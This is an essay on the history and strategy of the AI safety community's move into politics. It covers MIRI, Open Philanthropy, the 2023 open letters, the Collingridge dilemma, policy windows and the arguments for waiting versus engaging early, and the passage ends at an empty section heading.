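# When technical risk communities should enter politics, and what starting late costs

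## What political engagement means, and how AI safety avoided it until 2023

A technical risk community is a group of researchers, together with their funders and organisations, who share specialist knowledge of a technology and a belief that it is dangerous. The physicists who worried about atomic weapons in the 1940s and the molecular biologists who worried about genetic engineering in the 1970s were examples. The AI safety community took shape in the early 2000s. Its members study how advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control or otherwise cause catastrophe, and what might prevent it. Every such community has to decide when to take its belief to legislators, parties and voters. Most people in AI safety put off doing so for about two decades. Many of them then entered politics within a few months in 2023, and they have argued ever since about whether waiting was prudent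 or a damaging mistake.

### Forms of engagement

Political engagement means any attempt to change what governments do. Its forms differ in exposure, meaning how many people learn of the community's demands and how hard those demands are to withdraw.

Private briefings, in which a researcher explains the danger to an official or legislator without journalists present, carry the least exposure. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that ControlAI, a British campaign group, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them came to support its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. Testimony puts similar views on the public record, where opponents can quote them years later.

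An expert can brief officials or testify without recommending anything, by describing a hazard and leaving the remedy to the committee. An expert who backs a remedy is engaging in advocacy, which means recommending or supporting a policy through conventional channels such as testimony, articles and meetings with officials. Advocacy can seek changes other than new statutes. The discussion of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), an essay on AI governance, mentions court cases, boycotts, corporate charters and the voluntary standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Boycotts and charters affect companies first, so they count as political engagement only when the campaigners also intend to influence a government.

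Working through expert channels means dealing with officials, companies and other specialists without trying to mobilise the public. A public campaign tries to mobilise people through open letters, advertisements, books and interviews. Activism is direct public action for political change, such as marches, protests and civil disobedience. In March 2026, for instance, demonstrators against the AI race gathered outside the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

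Election spending comes last because it marks out particular politicians as friends or enemies. In the United States, this money usually goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to Transformer, Leading the Future, a pro-industry network of super PACs whose backers include venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026 and claimed a total of $140 million.

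The order is only a rough guide. One magazine article can reach far more people than a small march, and a briefing can leak.

### Four clocks

Whether a community's move into politics is "early" or "late" depends on the reference point. There are at least four to choose from, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from people using different ones.

The evidence clock runs from conjecture, through laboratory demonstrations, to actual harm to people. The clock for the technology's spread runs from a few prototypes to a product that the economy cannot easily do without. The third clock tracks the growth of opposition. Almost nobody earns a living from the technology at the start, but later there are firms, investors, workers and customers with a reason to defend it, and eventually they hire lobbyists. The fourth clock is partisan sorting, in which supporters of opposing parties come to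 hold opposing views on an issue. Advocates can look for allies in either party until sorting has gone far, after which a legislator's party largely determines their vote.

Political engagement can be early by one measure and late by another. In 2017, when the most famous AI systems played board games, a warning about extinction was early by every measure. By 2026 the industry had a nine-figure election fund, so engagement was late relative to the opposition. The evidence made timing harder to judge. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of a book by two prominent advocates of a halt to AI development, Kraus (2025) judged that nobody yet knew how hard it would be to make a superhuman system safe, whether an unsafe one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what would happen in the world before anyone built it. A community can therefore be too late for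 a lobbyist counting votes while it is still too early for a sceptic who wants proof.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of how the first two clocks interact comes from David Collingridge, a technology policy scholar at Aston University in Britain. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a technology is easy to steer early on, when "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, but that by the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The car, whose history Collingridge studied, is a standard example. Governments started making manufacturers clean up their cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, as the legal scholar Edward Parson recalls in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016).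 By then drivers and manufacturers had arranged their lives and businesses around the existing product. Parson puts particular weight on these groups. On his reading, control becomes hard because, as a technology spreads, people with an interest in keeping it organise around it.

Writers on AI have adopted the idea largely unchanged. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. It cites generative AI, which companies released rapidly and deployed widely before many of its risks became apparent.

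Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out in response to those who cite him more fatalistically. In Genus and Stirling's account, his remedies assume that decision-makers will make mistakes. They should therefore keep several technical options open, and prefer technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to correct over large, capital-intensive ones with long lead times. Part of this is what economists call option value, the benefit of postponing a choice until more is known. Collingridge thought experts were prone to optimism and to serving the large organisations that commission their work, but he saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates, and he expected them to disagree in public.

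Regulators have done better since 1980 than the starkest version of the dilemma implies. Parson finds that they have done well when a new technology causes harm by a familiar route, such as a known pollutant, because they can work out the danger before the product spreads. They have also done well with civil aviation and nuclear power, whose operators built precaution into a limited number of installations or standardised designs, and with risks that come from research itself rather than from products already on sale. Parson's hard cases are those where the causal mechanism is new, where the harm depends on how people and governments respond, or where the risk involves "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". Advanced AI, as its critics describe it, fits all three descriptions.

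### Policy windows

Even a government with the knowledge and power to act will usually be busy with something else. The political scientist John Kingdon built a theory around this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the theory as centering on three separate streams: problems people want solved, policies specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A policy window is a short period when the three come together and a law can pass.

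For example, Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the US drug industry since 1959, but his bill to tighten regulation was in trouble by the summer of 1962. Then American newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress passed a strengthened bill that October. Kefauver had not foreseen thalidomide, and much of his original concern was with prices, but his bill was already before Congress when the news broke.

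The practical lesson most readers take from Kingdon is to prepare policy solutions in advance. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that specialists may have to do this because policymakers' attention tends to lurch to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch. They add that many policy windows open, but most close before anyone uses them. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a window can open when a new problem appears, an old one is redefined, the administration or parliament changes, or the national mood shifts. Only some of these events happen on a schedule.

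Two complications matter for technical risks. The first is lead time, the time between deciding to engage and having an enforced policy, which includes hiring, building relationships, passing a law and putting it into effect. A community that starts hiring on the day the window opens may find it shut before the staff have made the contacts they need. The second is related to Collingridge's dilemma, because a community can be ready politically and still have no measure that it knows to work. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists windows closing before viable solutions have enough evidence behind them among the consequences of poor agenda management.

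### MIRI and "Politics is the Mind-Killer"

The oldest organisation in AI safety was founded to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, started it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

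From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI's staff mostly built communities of people interested in reasoning well and in risks to human survival. The most important gathered around the website LessWrong, whose members call themselves rationalists. After 2013, MIRI concentrated on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and from 2017 it concentrated on research that involved more engineering. Its outreach in these years was mainly to people who might do technical work.

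Yudkowsky published *Politics is the Mind-Killer* on 18 February 2007, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Politics is the Mind-Killer*. The short essay gave the community its best-known maxim about politics. Yudkowsky argued that being on the wrong side of a political argument could get our ancestors killed, so people today treat arguments as soldiers, supporting all those for their own side and attacking all those against it. Scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work, he wrote, stop doing so once a question becomes partisan. His main example was a textbook AI puzzle, which said that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, and asked whether Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. Yudkowsky asked what purpose the example served other than to distract readers and make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field.

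Yudkowsky's advice was narrow. He said that people making a point about science or rationality should avoid examples from contemporary politics, and that people making a point about politics should use a historical example such as Louis XVI. He added that he was not telling anyone to be apolitical. Someone writing about the banning of evolution from schools should discuss it, but without blaming the whole Republican Party.

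The maxim spread more widely than the advice behind it. In June 2021 Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher close to the community, published *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, in which he counted 32 well-rated LessWrong posts that cited the essay. He granted that Yudkowsky had not told readers to avoid politics. But he worried that people who doubted their own ability to stay level-headed might avoid the subject, never get practice at it, and so confirm the doubt. Over time, he suggested, such a culture would select for people who already disliked politics. Critch based this partly on speculation and partly on personal experience, and it is hard to test. Members of the community had already been complaining about the maxim for years. One LessWrong post from 2012 was titled "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer".

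Critch also wrote that, for a time, influential rationalists deliberately avoided discussing whose interests powerful AI would serve, for a reason unrelated to clear thinking. They feared that the subject would lead companies and states to compete, or even fight, over the answer. He had avoided it too. Yudkowsky, whom Critch quotes with permission, called the early sense of common purpose among people thinking about advanced AI "a fragile equilibrium", and held Elon Musk partly responsible for breaking it. The fear had some basis. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought the danger to a wide public and, as Transformer notes, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI, one of the companies now racing to build such systems.

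Ridicule also discouraged political engagement. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Critch recalled that in response to remarks like this, MIRI's friends spent their effort arguing that a technical problem existed at all, so questions about who should govern the technology had to wait.

### The research-first years, 2014 to 2021

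Money arrived in the mid-2010s and went mostly to research. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna do much of their giving. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and argument. In 2016, its leader, Holden Karnofsky, gave reasons to be cautious about political attention. Daniel Dewey ran its grants on AI risk. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) told an effective altruism audience that the foundation saw a better than 10% chance, by 2036, of AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and that its strategy was "field building".

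Dewey reasoned that the world would have much better prospects if experienced professionals were already thinking about the long-term effects of transformative AI when it arrived. Without them, it might come as a surprise. Nobody could test interventions by running experiments on the future of civilisation, he thought, but a funder could measure whether a field was growing. So the foundation funded professors, including Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, and planned fellowships for doctoral students and workshops at academic conferences. It also entered a partnership with OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

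Policy was the weaker half of the plan. Dewey separated misalignment, the technical problem, from "strategic risks", the ways governments and companies might react to the prospect of powerful AI, for example with an arms race. He said effective altruists had historically given strategic risks less attention, and the foundation was "not really sure how to build this field". He could find no academic discipline whose members already had the right skills. He hoped for research into what influential actors should do in different scenarios, so that professional strategists would be ready when the time came. The foundation was in touch with government groups, think tanks and people in technology policy, and it was making a few experimental grants, but Dewey mentioned no bill or campaign.

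Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the whole period an "inside game". People who took part tended to agree, at least in hindsight. In a survey from about 2024 that Transformer cites, 17 prominent figures in AI safety were mainly critical of the community for arguing too theoretically and being too insular when they named its big mistakes.

### Exceptions

AI safety never avoided politics completely. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others set up in 2014, was public from the start. Its first open letter, in January 2015, asked for research on making AI safe and beneficial. A second, that July, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. This was clearly a political demand, though it concerned weapons that engineers could nearly build already, rather than the loss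 of control over superhuman machines. The institute also drew up principles at a conference at Asilomar, California, in 2017, and the state's legislature endorsed them the following year without giving them legal force.

In July 2017, Elon Musk told the National Governors Association that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilisation and urged the governors to regulate it before the harm appeared. He had donated to AI safety and co-founded OpenAI, but he was not one of the community's researchers, and no organised effort to write or pass such a law followed his speech.

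In January 2019, Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, giving experts a dedicated institution for advising government. Its first director was Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. Its analysts wrote for officials on subjects such as semiconductors, technical talent and China's AI programme, but did not campaign. In 2022, Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance, ran for Congress in Oregon with more than $10 million of support from a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Flynn campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics and lost the Democratic primary in May.

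In the exchange under *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed Critch's diagnosis. He thought the rationalist and effective altruist communities were nearly as interested in AI governance as in technical alignment, and far more interested in it than other AI researchers were. His rough guess was that 10 to 20% of the communities' work on AI dealt with situations involving several AI systems or several parties, compared with under 2% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2020. He agreed that the communities avoided trying to shift the balance of power, but defended this as a choice to look for outcomes from which everyone gains. Critch replied that the community should be compared with the people who actually shape events, and that by this standard it was weak at both thinking about power and using it.

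The two men disagreed about whether the community had neglected politics as a subject, but hardly disagreed about whether it took part. Before 2023, some AI safety researchers studied government and some advised it, but almost nobody in the field was trying to pass a law about the risk that most worried the community.

### The turn of 2023

The mood at MIRI was bleak by then. In December 2020 its leaders had conceded that the research programme begun in 2017 had largely failed. Kraus recounts that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. Some members drew a different conclusion. One of them, the researcher Katja Grace, argued in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that the idea of slowing AI down should be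 taken seriously.

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. A week later Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that six months was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by international agreement. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of scientists and public figures signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

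Politicians responded faster than the community had expected. Harlan Stewart, of MIRI's communications team, recalls that the *TIME* article was the most viewed page on the magazine's site for a week and led to a question at a White House press briefing. In December, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators invited sixteen people, including MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, to a bipartisan forum on AI and "doomsday scenarios". Schumer opened it by asking each guest to estimate the probability of such a scenario.

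In January 2024 Bourgon announced that MIRI would put policy and public communication first, after two decades with research at or near the centre of its work. He said that hope for a technical solution had fallen, because alignment research had made little progress compared with what the problem required and some staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. In a poll of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast put human-level AI nine years away. Hope for politics had risen a little, and Bourgon pointed to the reception of Yudkowsky's article and interviews, the public statements by Hinton and Bengio, and the Senate forum. Policymakers and ordinary people who heard the argument for the first time had reacted more sensibly than MIRI had predicted.

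MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If the political will for that was lacking, Bourgon wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project later. He thought this groundwork was worth laying even if nobody acted on it soon, because a serious but survivable AI disaster might change minds. This is close to Kingdon's advice to have a proposal ready before the window opens. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than anything else.

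One MIRI staff member dissented on record with the announcement, arguing that research remained the institute's main strength, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators, scientific advisers and the laboratories' own decision-makers would achieve more over the next one to three years than appeals to the public. MIRI made some room for this view. It continued its alignment research and, as Stewart reports, started a technical governance team to study gaps in existing safety proposals and answer requests for comment from bodies such as the European Union and the United Nations. The team began with two people and planned to grow to between five and eight by the end of the year. MIRI's status as a charity limited how far it could pursue legislation itself, so it worked with organisations that were freer to do so. In February 2024 a California state senator introduced SB 1047, which became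 the community's first big legislative fight.

The habit of avoiding politics lasted longer on LessWrong than at MIRI. In April 2025, commenters on *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* judged that about 12 to 15% of a sample of the site's AI posts were about policy. A year later, Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which became one of the site's most popular posts of the previous twelve months. A reply, *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, pointed out that many of the same readers still considered electoral politics pointless or counterproductive, and asked how they expected such a law to pass.

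## The case for waiting

Some of the people who kept AI safety out of politics before 2023 explained why at the time. Their reasons depended on what AI could do, who was building it and who was listening. All of that has changed since 2016, so arguments that were sound then may no longer apply in late 2026.

### Premature regulation

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, at 10% or more within 20 years. But he also thought that people working on the problem could easily do harm. He believed publicity had already led to exaggerated coverage, and that more publicity could bring "premature and/or counterproductive regulation".

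He expected regulation in 2016 to slow systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or to drive research underground or abroad. If the foundation paid people to talk about the misuse of AI, they would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible, which would make such regulation more likely. AI researchers who opposed it might then turn against any discussion of the risks.

This argument holds only if existing AI is mostly harmless and lawmakers are poor at predicting what will come next. Both were true in 2016. Karnofsky illustrated the technical problem with a program that played Atari games, and a law drafted around such programs would probably have missed the language models that followed. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the precedent of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping and was made mostly obsolete almost immediately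 by the personal computer. Karnofsky was right about the press, too. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a 2015 review of Bostrom's book, Brundage complained that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas were common. There was less evidence that researchers would turn hostile. Karnofsky's team asked 35 of them for a conversation, spoke to 25, and met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, though a few likely sceptics declined to talk.

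As of late 2026, the first half of the premise no longer holds. The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, writes on its page *Navigating Transformative AI* that there is a "strong possibility" that AI will soon outperform humans in nearly all cognitive domains. It is hard to call AI laws premature now, though lawmakers can still write bad ones.

Karnofsky was worried about rules, but the best reply, which also applies to 2016, is that much political engagement does not ask for them. Governments also need the legal power to demand information from companies, and staff who understand the technology. Winter and Bullock point out that these take years to build, so someone who in 2016 gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years had good reason to start then. Karnofsky accepted part of this. He wanted to fund institutions that would publicly analyse "whether and when"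 governments should step in, even if they concluded that governments should not do so for the foreseeable future.

### Not knowing which policies help

Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grants on AI governance, had a deeper worry that a policy could pass, work as intended and still make a catastrophe more likely. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, written in late 2020, he gave the example of tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might make AI safer or might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. He called this "sign uncertainty" because nobody knew whether the overall effect would be good or bad.

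Sign uncertainty matters to funders because it lowers the expected value of a grant. Muehlhauser imagined a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of achieving roughly nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the chance of achieving nothing is instead 40%, and there is a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units, and each one costs $50,000. A funder with a fixed limit on the cost per unit may turn the grant down, even though it is twice as likely to help as to harm.

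Muehlhauser went further in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), written for people whose main concern is the long-term future. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with veterans of the field and found very little consensus, possibly less than a few years earlier. They did not even agree on whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. He suggested that people build credibility in government and industry in the meantime, so that they could help once there was more "strategic clarity".

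On 17 April 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4, Muehlhauser partly changed his mind. His *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) proposed licences for developing the most capable models, tracking of advanced chips, mandatory reporting of some AI incidents, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. Half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and he thought this justified ambitious regulation. But he warned that none of his ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any of them could prove harmful. Within the previous year, he had gone from weakly supporting semiconductor subsidies to weakly opposing them.

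The ignorance was real in 2016, and it remains for the largest proposals. MIRI wants an international halt, while Winter and Bullock think a treaty prohibiting frontier development would be bad policy. Smaller measures are less divisive. California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to publish their policies on catastrophic risks, and the European Union's code of practice contains similar requirements.

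Those smaller measures are also the best reply to Muehlhauser's earlier position. Incident reporting, which he compared to the rules in aviation, lets a government see what is happening without committing it to faster or slower development. People who disagree about the right speed can therefore all support it. Drafting could have begun in 2020, when he was still unsure about almost everything else.

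### The alliance with AI companies

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a large following in the community, says readers' most common question to him about AI safety was why its supporters did not fight AI companies the way environmentalists fight oil companies. He answered in 2022 in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those most capable of feeling shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044, though he said the dates were made up. He added that the companies paid for safety teams that did good work, and that most AI researchers were neutral or friendly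 towards AI safety. A hostile campaign might lead those researchers to see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

The two sides shared more than a tactical alliance. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a response to Alexander, pointed out that people on both sides hoped for a technological utopia. Some people also belonged to both sides. Muehlhauser, for example, was an unpaid member of Anthropic's board when he published his twelve ideas.

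Alexander's argument requires the leading companies to be more careful than their rivals and to be allies worth keeping. This was plausible in 2016, when OpenAI was a new nonprofit and Karnofsky described its work as partly an effort to reduce the risks. In late 2026 the three companies Alexander named still make the strongest public models, so a campaign against the leaders would still target them. But they are less reliable allies now. OpenAI had become a company worth roughly $730 billion by 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*), and AI executives are among the backers of Leading the Future, the industry's election fund.

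Alexander's point about shame applies to a campaign against particular companies, but much less to a law that binds all of them. He was willing to accept such a law, though it offended his libertarian instincts. His objection to regulation was that American law does not apply in China. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace restated the objection as a worry that if Americans slow down, the outcome depends on the competence and values of whoever goes fast elsewhere, and then answered it. This worry has grown, since the best Chinese models are now only months behind. But when Alexander told AI policy specialists how hard an agreement with China would be, they asked whether it would be harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

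In 2023, a commenter on Akash's post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* gave a harsher reply, arguing that the community had created the race it feared, because the frontrunners were all companies with roots in AI safety.

### Warnings that start a race

According to one recollection on Astral Codex Ten, an AI race was the one thing everybody in the early 2010s was trying to avoid. The usual account of how they failed starts with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. According to a commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, Elon Musk and Sam Altman both read it, and both met Bostrom in 2015. They co-founded OpenAI that December. Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", the Indian newspaper DT Next reports. Yudkowsky had already helped OpenAI's first rival by introducing DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010.

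Court documents from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show how a warning can turn into a reason to build. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). A month later, he suggested holding back a public letter about regulation until the new laboratory was under way, and Musk replied, "Agree on all" (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*).

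It is hard to say how much of this Bostrom caused. Roytburg reports that Musk gave a different explanation under oath in April 2026, telling the jury that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk was a party to the case, and the dates may not support his account. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) opens its history of the AI race at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, with Page among the guests. If the quarrel took place there, Altman had made his proposal weeks earlier. Google had already bought DeepMind in January 2014, months before Bostrom's book came out. The warnings probably helped to create OpenAI and so brought the race forward. Without them, large companies still seem unlikely to have stayed away from such a valuable technology for long.

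Staying silent can prevent a race only if the people able to start one have not yet noticed what there is to win. By 2016 that was only partly true, because OpenAI already existed, though most governments were paying little attention. It is clearly no longer true. Stuart Russell, an expert witness called by Musk's lawyers at the same trial, testified that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI is itself a threat to humanity (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

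The OpenAI story is also a poor argument against going to legislators and voters. The people who acted on the warning were founders and investors, who could respond by building something. Musk testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). But he and Altman agreed to start the laboratory first and make the public case for regulation later. If anything, the episode shows the danger of warning mainly people who can build the technology.

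### Half-aware governments

A more recent version of the argument holds that governments are most dangerous when they are moderately aware of advanced AI. While officials know little about superintelligence, ordinary worries about jobs, children or deepfakes can still produce rules that slow AI down. Once they see that advanced AI could give one country a decisive advantage over its rivals, they treat China as the threat and speed up. They have a strong reason to stop only when they understand that the AI itself might escape everyone's control. A campaign that teaches officials about the advantage but not the risk of losing control could therefore leave the world worse off than no campaign.

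This is a conjecture, and nobody has measured the curve. It also treats several beliefs as one quantity. An official can believe that superintelligence is possible without believing that the first country to build it would control it, so what campaigners teach matters as well as how much attention they get.

In 2016, when few officials thought about superintelligence, the argument favoured discretion. It is a much weaker case for silence now, because other people are drawing officials' attention to the subject. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in his *Situational Awareness* essays that a government-run "AGI Manhattan Project" was necessary and inevitable, perhaps from 2027 or 2028. The White House called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. If Washington is already in the dangerous middle, people worried about losing control of AI would help to keep it there by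 staying silent.

### One chance at a first impression

Muehlhauser wanted people to build credibility "both deserved and perceived" over many years before they tried to use it. Such advice reflects a fear that a community gets only one chance to introduce itself. Legislators who first hear about extinction from an amateurish campaign may decide that the subject is for cranks and ignore better evidence later. A bad start could also tie the issue to one party. Researchers have run experiments on whether advocacy damages scientists' credibility, but it is harder to test how long a legislator remembers a movement's first campaign.

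The fear makes sense only if the audience has no impression yet and the community can control the first one. In 2016 the first condition mostly held, since most politicians had probably given the subject little thought. But the community could not control the first impression. Musk had already met the president, and Karnofsky thought there had been enough attention, some of it exaggerated, to make premature government intervention "a live risk". By 2026 neither condition holds. Legislatures have passed AI laws, and Roytburg describes Musk telling a jury that AI "could kill us all", using *The Terminator* as an illustration.

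The best evidence against the fear is that policymakers in 2023 took a blunt warning better than MIRI had predicted. Supporters of waiting can answer that policymakers received it well because it came after ChatGPT, with Hinton's and Bengio's names attached. That may be right, and one case cannot settle the question. But a community that avoids politics until the important moment will have little practice, and so will be poorly prepared for an introduction that supposedly cannot be repeated.

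### Waiting with and without an end condition

Staying out of politics has option value only for people who plan to use the option. They can say what discovery or event would change their minds, they are looking for it, and they are preparing to act when it comes. People with no such condition are avoiding politics rather than waiting to learn, and they can always find a reason to wait another year.

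Karnofsky took a position between the two. He asked for analysis of when regulation would make sense, and promised to review the foundation's progress in about a year. But he did not say what capability, accident or date would make regulation timely.

Muehlhauser came closer to waiting in order to learn, because he wanted strategic clarity first. He thought that if a decisive period for AI came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, and his foundation was preparing people for it through a technology policy fellowship. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* was an attempt to supply the clarity. It went to 229 people with knowledge of the field in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. It covered their overall plans for managing AI and their views on funding 53 possible goals.

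Nobody could tell when there was enough clarity. Muehlhauser admitted in 2021 that several people, himself included, had spent years on such research without clearly improving matters. New products and public demand ended the wait before the research produced that clarity. When Muehlhauser published his policy ideas in 2023, he said that much had changed and that many people had been asking him for ideas after the recent advances in AI, but he did not say that there was now enough clarity.

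There is less sign that people outside the foundation were waiting for any condition to be met. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that when he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they tended to assume that others were handling it, or that it might be secret. Transformer describes a field that deliberately excluded the public because its members thought a small group with access to researchers, executives and policymakers could do the job alone. Better evidence about the danger would not by itself have given them a reason to change that approach. The community's main funder was trying to learn, but its condition was too vague to recognise when it was met, while many others simply avoided electoral and public politics.

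Winter and Bullock propose a more careful kind of waiting, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal powers. Most of this preparation will have been unnecessary if AI progress stalls, but governments may have to regulate if serious dangers to the public start to appear. They want the work to start now because they expect it to be too late for a proportionate response by the time the risks are unmistakable. Legislatures would have to provide the money and the powers, so even people who want to wait before regulating AI need to go into politics first.

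## The case for starting early and openly

People who wanted AI safety to enter politics sooner argue that the community dismissed politics without seriously trying it, and that influence takes so long to build that anyone who waits until they need it will be late. Few of them think Congress would have passed a law against dangerous AI in 2016.

### A double standard

Katja Grace opened her December 2022 essay for AI Impacts with an imagined conversation. Some people decide to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, because otherwise AI might kill everyone. They give up after 15 years. When someone then suggests stopping the dangerous machines from being built, they reply that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and they aren't delusional. Grace thought the community had a double standard for ambition. It made huge efforts to overcome huge obstacles in technical research, but treated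 obstacles to slowing AI down as reasons to drop the subject.

She had no strong view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI was wise, but her first guess was "probably", and she wanted people to think hard before dismissing the idea. Besides legislation, her list of methods included persuading researchers to switch projects, getting laboratories to agree in advance on when they would pause, and restricting the supply of computing power.

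Grace used a simple game to answer the fear of losing a race to a less careful rival. Two players each own ten units of wealth. Building a weapon costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, so it always pays to build. Grace then added a 50% chance that everything both players own is destroyed if either or both of them build. A player who builds alone now loses one unit on average, and neither player loses anything if both hold back. If the other player builds, joining in costs six units on average and holding back costs ten. The best move is therefore to copy the other player. With these payoffs, it always pays to build if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never if it is above 90%.

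Grace made up the numbers, so they don't give real thresholds. The game does show that having a rival is not enough to justify racing. Each side's best move depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is and what it expects the other to do, and diplomats and campaigners can influence both beliefs. But a government that puts the danger at 5% will still want to race.

She also thought ordinary people were easier to convince than the community assumed. She cited a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10%, and conversations with strangers, including a make-up artist who ranted at length about advanced AI. The conversations are only anecdotes, but a few months later MIRI was also pleasantly surprised by how easy people were to convince.

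### How ordinary is restraint?

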